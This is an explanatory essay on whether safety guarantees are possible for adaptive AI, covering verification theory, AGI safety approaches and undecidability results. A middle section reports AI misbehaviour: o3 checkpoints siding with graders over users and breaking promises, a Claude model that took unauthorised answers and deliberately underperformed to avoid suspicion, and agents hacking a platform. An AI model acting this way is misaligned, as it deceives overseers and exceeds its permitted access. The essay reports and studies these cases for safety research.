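# Theoretical guarantees for adaptive, fallible AI systems in unknown environments

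## What does the claim say, and what is a guarantee?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle tasks and surroundings as varied as those people handle, including ones its designers didn't foresee. AI safety is the study of how to keep such machines, and the narrower ones already in use, from causing harm. In older branches of engineering, the builders of a dangerous machine can often support their safety claims with mathematics. For instance, a control engineer can prove that a controller will keep a pressure or a temperature within limits. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could prove similar claims for an AI system that learns as it operates, makes mistakes and works in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

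*Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015) is a four-page paper for the 2015 AGI conference in Berlin. One sentence in its introduction says that AI safety research is "hampered since we don't know how AGI would work", and that "mathematical or hard theoretical guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems" in unpredictable and unknown environments.

That sentence makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is about what researchers did not know at a particular date, and it would stop being true once somebody built an AGI or settled on a design. The second is about the systems themselves, and Bieger and colleagues mean it to hold even for someone who has the blueprint and the full source code.

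The word "impossible" also has two senses. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the 2015 sentence to support the view that AI safety is unprovable. He also cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between impossibility that someone has proved from stated axioms and impossibility in the sense of "I can't see any way to do that". Bieger and colleagues state no theorem, so their "impossible" rests on an informal argument. In either sense, a single guarantee for a system of the kind they describe would refute the claim, so whether it holds depends largely on what counts as a guarantee.

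### The argument of 2015

The argument begins with limited resources. Computation takes energy, hardware and time, and sensible decisions require relevant knowledge, which nobody acquires instantly. Even with the right data, a system cannot draw every conclusion, because infinitely many inferences are possible at any moment. So even a very powerful AI has limits that make it fallible, meaning that it will sometimes err because it lacks some piece of knowledge or has put its effort in the wrong place.

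An artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to cope with environments its designers did not foresee, and Bieger and colleagues think that hand-coding the necessary knowledge is nearly impossible. The system must therefore adapt. It has to break unfamiliar phenomena into parts with identifiable properties, refine its understanding of them as it learns, and store its experience so that it can retrieve what is relevant later. It may also improve its own mechanisms. Both conditions already appear in Wang's definition of intelligence, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) adopts. Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

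An adaptive system's behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. Its response to a new situation depends mostly on how experience has shaped its original motivations and knowledge. Two copies of one program with different histories may act differently, so the source code alone does not determine what either will do. If the environment is also unknown, meaning that the designers cannot fully list its rules before the system acts in it, they cannot foresee the system's experience either. Bieger and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the middle-to-long-term behaviour of such a system. In their abstract they go further and conclude that, because design and initial state do not fully determine behaviour, no mathematical guarantee of safety is available.

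Bieger and colleagues were responding to proposals to slow or stop AGI research until theorists could guarantee its safety. If theorists never can, they argue, waiting gains nothing. They would rather build early systems in the laboratory, study how they behave and improve them by the ordinary scientific method. They expect the first AGI to start out as a "baby", with no experience and only the resources its makers allow it. It could not yet persuade its keepers to release it or hide its abilities from them, so confinement, virtual worlds, resets and monitoring should work, and its keepers could halt its development whenever they grew uncomfortable. Meanwhile, its keepers would teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. The plan depends on having time to intervene. Bieger and colleagues argue that there would be time, since even in the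 most extravagant forecasts no system goes from harmless to existentially threatening in a single step.

Another researcher shared this outlook. The Future of Life Institute's profile *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* describes a project called EXPAI, in which an agent grows "from baby beginnings", makes small, reversible changes to itself, and keeps the ones that work in practice. Its makers test it in complex, unforeseen environments instead of relying only on a proof.

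### The five parts of a guarantee

Formal verification is mathematical proof, usually checked by computer, that a model of a system behaves as it should. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. It outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. The property must be written as a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour. "The lift is safe" is too vague, but *LTL Reactive Synthesis with a Few Hints* (2023) gives a usable clause for a two-floor lift, which is that a lift with open doors at one floor is never at the other floor in the next step.

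For AI systems it helps to add two more parts: the probability with which the property holds, and whatever else the proof takes for granted. A guarantee then has this form:

*For every environment e in the class E: if the assumptions A hold, the probability that system S, acting in e, has property Φ is at least 1 − δ.*

If δ = 0 and the proof is deductive, this is a hard guarantee, meaning that it has no exceptions when its assumptions hold. A guarantee is partial if it covers only one component, one property or a restricted class of environments, or if it holds only with a stated probability.

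A thermostat is a simple example of all this. The one in *DesCert* (2022), a report on certifying safety-critical software, must keep a room between two temperatures, Low and High. It turns the heater on when the sensor reads below Low + Δ and off when the sensor reads above High − Δ, where Δ is a safety margin. The sensor may be wrong by up to ε degrees. The room warms or cools by at most ρ degrees per second, and the heater takes up to τ seconds to respond.

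Take the worst case at the cold end. The true temperature can sink to Low + Δ − ε before the sensor is bound to notice, and during the delay it can fall by another ρτ. The room therefore stays above Low as long as

Δ − ε ≥ ρτ,

and the same condition protects the upper limit. In the example the thermometer takes a reading every tenth of a second, a message needs up to another tenth, and the controller acts every half second, which makes a delay of about 0.7 seconds. Suppose the sensor error is at most half a degree and the room changes by at most a tenth of a degree per second. Then the margin must be at least 0.57 degrees.

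A small change to any one of the five parts produces a different claim, and often a false one:

- **Property.** "The room is between Low and High from the moment of switching on" is false, because a cold room takes time to warm up and a heater cannot cool a room that starts out too hot.
- **Environments.** If the class includes hot summer afternoons, the room can climb past High with the heater off, whatever the margin.
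- **Probability.** If one reading in a thousand is wrong by more than ε, certainty is gone and only a probabilistic claim can replace it.
- **Assumptions.** If the delay doubles, a margin of 0.57 degrees is too small and the proof no longer goes through.
- **System.** If the manufacturer ships a thermostat that learns its own switching points, the proof covers a product that is no longer on the wall.

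Nobody could predict from this thermostat's design whether the heater will be on at noon next Tuesday, because that depends on the weather. The guarantee still holds because it covers every course the weather can take within the class. Guaranteeing a property is easier than predicting behaviour, and the last step of the 2015 argument moves from one to the other.

Designers can also lose a guarantee by adding requirements to it. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) gives the example of a lift that serves three floors, moves at most one floor at a time, goes up only if someone has pressed a button, and must eventually answer every call. A controller can meet that specification. But if the designer also requires the lift to keep returning to every floor forever, no controller can, because the lift has to stay at the bottom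 if nobody ever presses a button. The paper's algorithm searches for an assumption that would make the new specification achievable, and in this case it finds that it is enough to assume people will always eventually press a button again. The stronger guarantee then applies only to buildings where people keep calling the lift.

Unlike the thermostat and the lift, an adaptive system does not follow fixed rules. For an agent that generates its own policies (its rules for choosing actions), *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines safety as the condition that every state the agent could reach, under any policy it might generate, lies in the safe set. It adds that for open-ended agents, a direct check of this condition may be intractable or may succeed only vacuously. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out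 a further difficulty, which is that designers of AI systems know the environment only in part, whereas correctness for ordinary software is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine it runs on. One way around this, according to the same paper, is to verify that a system acts correctly given the knowledge it has, which is a different property from acting correctly.

### Kinds of guarantee

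A *certain* guarantee rules out failure whenever its assumptions hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for example, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions".

A *probabilistic* guarantee sets an upper limit on the chance of failure. The standard example in machine learning is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) result, which says that a learner given enough independent examples will, with high probability, find a rule with a low error rate. The result holds for any distribution of examples, but *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that it requires a fixed learning algorithm and a fixed set of candidate rules. It also assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says that probabilistic guarantees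 are more feasible for complex systems than worst-case ones, but that they can miss rare events and are less reliable when the inputs change. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) nonetheless recommends them as the most promising target for robots and vehicles, where proving safety in every possible scenario is too hard.

An *asymptotic* guarantee concerns the long run. A learning thermostat might come with a proof that its estimate of the room's cooling rate converges to the true rate, and that it will eventually hold the temperature in range. The proof doesn't guarantee that the temperature will be in range on any particular night in the first winter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction when it ranks verification methods. A search that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever ranks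 below one with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time.

Any of these guarantees may also be *model-relative*, meaning that it is proved about a mathematical description and holds for the real system only so far as the description fits. *HyLTL* (2013) contains a thermostat example. With the heater off, the temperature x falls at the rate 0.2x. The heater comes on somewhere between 19 and 17 degrees and goes off between 21 and 23. In the model, a room that starts between 17 and 25 degrees is certain to stay between 15 and 25. The proof is valid for the model, but the model assumes that the heater responds at once and that it is zero degrees outside. If a real room cooled at this rate and the heater started more than about 0.63 time units after the temperature reached 17, the temperature would drop below 15. If it were minus 20 outside, the time available would shrink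 to about 0.28 units.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) call the statement about the model an abstract guarantee and the statement about the real machine an operational one. If the model has the property and the assumptions hold, the machine has the property too. They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, which suggests that many authors assume accurate sensing without stating it.

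A guarantee can account for the probability that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that if this probability is at most ε at each step, then a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that bound is about 37%. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that some current methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, some need fully known dynamics, and others do not scale to large domains. It argues that such assumptions fail in open-ended settings. This criticism is milder than the one from 2015 because it questions only whether the theorems' premises can be met, not whether the theorems are correct.

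A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Engineers often give up some completeness on purpose by letting the environment model include more behaviour than can really occur. This causes false alarms, and for a car in rush-hour traffic Seshia and colleagues expect so many that verification becomes useless in practice. For programs in general, no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete, because most questions about program behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

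### Assurance from theory and from experience

Assurance is justified confidence in a safety claim. Theoretical assurance is deduced from premises and can fail if one of them is false. Observing the system gives empirical assurance, which can fail when a new case differs from those already seen. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. Its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles, but this inference may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

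Both kinds appear in arguments that a real AI system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats the claims in such arguments as conditional propositions, not absolute guarantees. Some are only comparative, such as the claim that a new version is at least as safe as the last one on a given set of benchmarks.

*Safe Baby AGI* proposes a wholly empirical remedy, but the five parts still apply. Anyone who reports that a young system behaved well must still specify the system, the standard, the environment, the degree of confidence and the assumptions. Specifying the system is difficult when it is adaptive, because it keeps learning after the test and this changes the system that was tested.

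## Does not knowing how AGI would work prevent safety research?

Safety engineers normally begin with a design. They list the parts that could fail, work out what each failure would do, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2015 nobody could give them a design for AGI. Bieger and colleagues wrote that until researchers have running systems to analyse, any proposal about their safety "can only be based on weak conjecture".

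The argument has some force, because how a machine fails depends on how it works. Boilers can burst and bridges can buckle, but someone who had never seen either would struggle to guess what precautions each needs. People who work on safety before anyone knows how AGI would work may spend years preventing failures that the real system would never have had, and they couldn't find this out because they have nothing to test their ideas on.

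Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, gave the argument its best-known form. At a press event in Paris, reported by Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, he said that people struggle to imagine how a technology that does not yet exist could be safe. He compared this to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" and added that engineers did eventually make turbojets very reliable. In an interview with TIME, *Yann LeCun*, he called AI safety a complicated engineering problem that nobody has started work on, because there is still no good design for a superintelligent system. In an undated remark quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he set the comparison in 1920 instead and said that "until we have a semi credible design, we are discussing the sex of angels".

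The comparison is weaker than it looks, because some of the theory behind safe jet engines was decades older than the engines. LeCun lists thermodynamics, a nineteenth-century science, among the subjects that jet engineers needed. Engineers also learned a great deal from crashes, and TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety. LeCun accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people but denies that they could wipe out humanity. His case for waiting depends on that denial, which is itself a prediction about systems nobody has designed.

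LeCun also has a safety proposal, which is to hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that, by construction, it could not produce an output that violates its guardrails. Bieger and colleagues make general claims too, for instance that any AGI will have limited resources and will therefore make mistakes. If nobody could know anything about AGI without a design, they could not know this either, and their claim that guarantees are impossible would lose its main premise. So some knowledge must be available in advance, and the dispute is about how useful it is.

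### Theory before a design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Yudkowsky, argued for starting safety research early. Its researchers looked for problems that they could not solve even if the task were much easier, for example with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. They reasoned that a problem that remains after so much simplification probably does not come from the details of one architecture, so a solution should be useful whatever AGI turns out to look like.

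Their main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with diamond. Programmers do know, in principle, how to make such a computer maximise a score that comes out of an indestructible box. The computer treats every possible program, up to some length, as a hypothesis about the box, and discards those that conflict with its observations. It then takes the actions that the remaining hypotheses, weighted by simplicity, predict will score highest. It never has to examine how a hypothesis works, because only the predicted score matters. If the box can be broken, though, the best plan is very probably to open it and make it always give the highest score.

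No outside device scores the computer on how much diamond there is, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check which ones are bonded to four other carbon atoms. It also has to keep the same goal after it discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI's researchers did not know how to write that program, however large the computer. They also listed the problem of how an agent that rewrites its own code can trust the result.

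They supported this approach with precedents. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Claude Shannon showed otherwise in 1950 by describing a method for perfect play. The method was far too slow to run, but it introduced ideas that practical programs used, and 46 years later the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before there were computers. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* adds the example of cryptographers who prepare for quantum computers.

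MIRI's researchers also had a reason not to wait for experiments. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of oscillating. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless the programmers had thought to simulate radio waves.

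However, the precedents are all successes, and MIRI does not say how many early theories turned out to fit no later machine. Chess is also an unusually easy case, because its rules define exactly what counts as winning, and nobody has an equally exact definition of safety. Unlike chess programs, language models worked before anyone had a theory of why they worked, and a trained network has no labelled place to look for the carbon atoms. MIRI allowed for something like this by launching a second research programme, described in its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, for the case that AGI resembles existing machine learning. MIRI also described proofs about AGI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence" rather than certainty, since their assumptions might be wrong.

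### A guarantee for every rational agent

A more ambitious reply is to prove something about every AGI at once. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, starts with limits that no intelligence can escape. Suppose someone owns 1,000 books and wants to find the best 500 to keep by comparing every possible selection. Writing n for 500, the number of selections is greater than

4ⁿ / (2n + 1),

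which is about 10²⁹⁸. A processor that checked a billion selections a second would need more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds, and one estimate of the computing capacity of the whole universe is only 10¹²⁰ operations. It makes no difference how the machine works or what it wants. In the same way, no AGI will ever square the circle with ruler and compass.

Kornai wants to bind AGIs to a moral principle as firmly as geometry binds them. The proof he has in mind comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that any agent able to act for a purpose and reason about it must accept a version of the Golden Rule. In outline, the agent reasons as follows:

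1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
3. I cannot act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Every other purposive agent has the same right, for the same reason.

If the argument is valid, an agent that violates the freedom or well-being of others contradicts itself, whatever its goals. According to Kornai, every AGI can reason and act for a purpose, so the argument would apply to all AGIs, even if no one knew their architecture.

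Kornai presents this as a research programme, not a finished result. Gewirth's argument fills 380 pages, and nobody had turned it into a formal proof. Philosophers disagree about whether it works, and Kornai quotes one, Kai Nielsen, who thought it "just has to be wrong". The fifth step is the weakest, because needing something does not obviously give anyone a right to it.

Kornai acknowledges that even a flawless proof would leave problems. An AGI might not recognise human beings as purposive agents, just as people rarely think of goldfish that way. It might also accept the argument but still act against it, as people do with principles they hold. Kornai hopes for, but does not prove, a further theorem that any more powerful system of reasoning also leads to Gewirth's principle. If the theorem held, agents that respected the principle would have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain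 those that did not.

The analogy with geometry fails here because an agent can easily harm people while contradicting itself, whereas no agent can square the circle, whether or not it has heard of the theorem. Gewirth's conclusion implies safe behaviour only if we assume that the agent will work through the argument and act on it. Kornai points out that Gewirth's reasoning ignores limits on time and resources, and a fallible system of the kind described in 2015 will sometimes fail to draw conclusions that follow from what it knows. The results that certainly hold for every AGI concern arithmetic and computation, and they do not rule out much harm.

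### Betting on a design

Researchers can also assume a design and study its consequences. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed working on the safety of what he called prosaic AGI, meaning AGI built with methods like those of existing machine learning, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought the chance that AGI would be built this way was above 10%.

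Christiano argued against waiting to learn how AGI would work. Let p be the probability of the most likely design. Someone who works on that design now has probability p of working on the right one, and knowing the design in advance would raise this to 1. Even if every design needed a completely different solution, that knowledge would make each hour of work at most 1/p times as valuable, which is ten times if p is 10%. Christiano expected the real factor to be smaller, because most proposals for making AI do what people want depend little on details of the architecture. He also warned against confidence that a problem has no solution, because that requires ruling out every possible solution, and this warning applies equally to the 2015 claim about guarantees.

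Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, instead assumes that AGI will learn and form motives roughly as a brain does, with one part that learns about the world and another that supplies innate drives, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do in people. He derives two broad approaches to safety from this assumption. Designers could try to control the system's goals directly, or work out which innate drives make people care about each other and build similar ones into it.

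This assumption supports a definite objection to the plan of raising a baby AGI well. A wolf or chimpanzee raised in a loving human family does not acquire human values, because it lacks the innate drives that a human upbringing works on. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its first surroundings, so later experience might override its upbringing. Byrnes thinks early experience matters, partly because an AGI might modify itself to make its early desires permanent, but he would want to understand the drives before planning the upbringing. If AGI turns out not to be brain-like, much of this analysis will be of little use, a risk that Christiano's calculation quantifies.

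### What happened when general-purpose agents arrived

Of these bets, Christiano's has held up best so far. The general-purpose agents of 2026 are large neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which scores a model's behaviour and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Christiano had worried that RL would optimise an easily calculated score instead of what people want. However, a model can get high scores either by doing what its developers intended or by doing whatever it predicts the grader (the automated process that gives the scores) will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which by watching the model.

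Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. According to one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other set reverses the preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show a model acting on it. If R₁ is the rate at which a copy uses a style that it believes the grader prefers and users dislike, and R₂ is the rate when it believes the reverse, then

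R₁ − R₂

is positive when the model sides with the grader. For their averages they compared log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a style that a model almost always or almost never uses leaves little room for the plain difference to grow.

They applied this to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just absorb documents better.

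In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then had to either break the promise or leave its task unfinished. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
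|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models whose leanings they already knew. The results were mostly correct, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Redwood Research supplied a model whose training had taught it to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in this model, compared with 33 in the original.

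The trend comes from only one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and it was weak or mixed on some tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But the study answers a question about motives by measuring a real system, and its method does not require knowing how o3 works inside.

Højmark and colleagues expect further RL to strengthen the tendency, because working out what the grader wants increases reward in almost every training environment. They doubt more varied training would be enough to remove it, since a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences can score as well as one that does what its developers intend.

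Safety proposals are not only conjecture, even if none of these systems is AGI, because the systems are general enough to cause the kind of trouble that safety researchers worried about, and researchers can test proposals on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face on their own initiative. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He was diagnosing an engineering failure in an existing system, which engineers can work on now.

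### Did AGI start as a baby?

Bieger and colleagues expected any practical AGI to "unavoidably start in a relatively harmless baby-like state". They thought a system could acquire vast amounts of knowledge once it learned to read and got access to the internet, and that its keepers should watch for signs that it was learning about warfare or subjugation.

Developers of language models do almost the reverse. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, much of it from the internet. By the time developers start to teach it how to behave, it has already learned a great deal about programming, persuasion and war, except where they have filtered the material out. The 2015 plan relied on an AI being unlikely to consider using skills it had never learned, but a pretrained model has picked up many skills that nobody specifically decided to teach it.

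The o3 checkpoints are consistent with this. Even the early one could write working code and break a promise to finish a job. In tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. The early checkpoint had already been through some RL, so it does not show what pretraining does by itself, but it was already much more capable than a baby. Bieger and colleagues also assumed that an early AI could not hide its abilities. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

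Part of the 2015 plan still applies. A newly pretrained model can act only through the tools and computers that its developers connect it to, and they can stop training, save a copy and study it, which made the o3 experiment possible. But they cannot rely on the model knowing too little to do harm. If LeCun is right about the sandboxes, containment depends on computer security good enough to hold a system that may know a lot about the subject.

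### What is still unknown

Developers of a language model know its architecture and training procedure because they wrote the code, but they mostly do not know how the trained network arrives at its answers. Researchers had no design to study in 2015. They now have the complete design but still cannot read the system's reasons from it, although they can prove some properties of trained networks without explaining them. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to its reasons either. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during RL and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

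Later designs are also uncertain. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build systems based on world models, which describe how the environment responds to a system's actions, at his company AMI. If systems like these replace language models, researchers will have to find out which of their results on language models still apply. The same problem could arise even if the architecture doesn't change. Højmark and colleagues are not sure that their method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone had implanted a belief and suppress the behaviour the test is meant to reveal.

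## Do the theorems on undecidability rule out safety proofs?

The theorems people cite most often against guaranteed safety are older than AI. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, from the text of any computer program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

Suppose a program D could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to determine whether that program stops when its input is its own text. G then does the opposite, running for ever if D's answer is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When G receives its own text, either answer D gives about G is wrong, so D cannot exist.

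A perfect checker for harm would solve the halting problem. Take any program T and any input I, and build a new program that works like this:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. If that run ever ends, do something harmful.

The new program does harm if and only if T stops on I. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever do harm could therefore tell, for every T and I, whether T stops on I, which is impossible.

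The same is true of properties other than harm. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved it for every property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property depends on what a program computes rather than how its text looks. For example, no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "danger", though it is easy to check whether the program's text contains that word.

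### Four applications to AI

The two-step program above comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They treat a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as its input. They assume that the program can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any other program. They also assume that the state of the world can contain any input such a computer could receive, and that the programming language includes an operation that harms humans. Containing the machine means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it run otherwise. They conclude that "no single algorithm can find a solution for an arbitrary instance" of this problem, which is a weaker claim than their title.

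In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) assume we already have a judge, a program that decides whether an AI's output is acceptable for a given input. They show that even with a judge, no program can decide for an arbitrary AI whether the judge would accept its output for every input. If such a program existed, an AI could contain a copy of it, run the copy on its own code, and misbehave if the verdict was favourable. But they also point out that there are infinitely many AIs that provably satisfy the judge, and that engineers can build them by combining proven components only in ways that preserve the guarantee. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture, because nobody can reliably establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

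Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two of these are possible together. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which requires a model that can carry out any computation. Agarwal notes that deployed language models do not strictly qualify, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For them, the argument relies on the result that verifying ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

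The rest of Agarwal's argument concerns tests, and it assumes that for any finite set of test inputs, an aligned and a misaligned system exist that give the same answers to all of them. In the paper's example, a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give identical results for θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06. In fact they give the same results for every aligned system as for θ = 0.06, so a sound tester would have to reject all the aligned ones. With n tests there is always a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and if the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies in the middle of it, the tester must wrongly reject aligned systems over a range of at least

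1 / (2(n + 1)).

This argument works only against a verifier that runs the system and sees nothing but its answers. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ needs only one comparison to tell 0.04 from 0.06. The argument therefore limits testing but not proof. The conclusion that no verifier has all three properties still holds if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, because it then follows from the part about computation alone.

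The most detailed of the four is Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The programs can express any computation and may run for ever. The rules are fixed and concern only visible behaviour, and the gatekeeper must support every verdict with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle compares three rules:

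| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let the published report depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

A record of a program opening the safe proves that it is a program that opens the safe, whatever it does next. But a program that has left the safe closed for a million steps may open it on the next one. A program that has published nothing yet may have stopped or may only be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every member of a category only if each member visibly does something, at some finite point, that settles its membership for good.

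One example is a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved, although there is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Another program searches for evidence that the gatekeeper's rulebook approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound rulebook can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe and is therefore safe. Every sound rulebook thus fails to approve at least one safe program, which is only slightly longer than the rulebook.

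Such cases seem to be rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and a test that ran each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status was known. In a separate test of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language, methods that gave a verdict only with a proof determined whether a program was safe in 98.2% of cases and were never wrong. But random programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI would write, particularly one trying to get past the gatekeeper.

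### What Gödel's theorem adds

Writers on AI safety often cite Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem together with these results. Gödel proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a computer, it neither proves nor refutes some arithmetical statements. For any such set, there are also safe programs whose safety the axioms cannot prove.

The undecidability theorems imply very little about any particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply to Alfonseca and colleagues from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compares the situation to ordinary mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, an engineer who wants to show that one controller is safe needs only one proof, and Gödel's theorem gives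 no reason to expect that proof to be impossible.

Unlike mathematicians, engineers can also change the problem. If nobody can prove that a program is safe, its designer can write a different one for the same job. In the Goldbach example, deleting the instruction that opens the safe would make the program safe whether or not the conjecture is true.

### One checker for all programs, or one proof for one program

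The theorems show that every checker fails to classify some program correctly. This does not imply that no AI can be proved safe. CSER gives the example of a provably safe program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, make the same point about calculators. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, yet manufacturers make reliable calculators.

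One way to avoid the problem is to write a program and its proof together, so that nobody has to analyse an unfamiliar program afterwards. Another is to use a sound verifier that rejects everything it cannot prove safe. Pérez-Acle states precisely when this second method works. Let P be the set of safe programs and O the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs a set A such that

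O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

and a computer must be able to decide whether a program belongs to A. If O contains every safe program, no such A exists. If O is small enough, one may be easy to find. For instance, a gatekeeper that has to admit only programs that load a number and return it can recognise them from their text.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will, in practice, have at least a small error rate. But these errors can all be false alarms, because a gatekeeper that admits only members of A never admits a harmful program.

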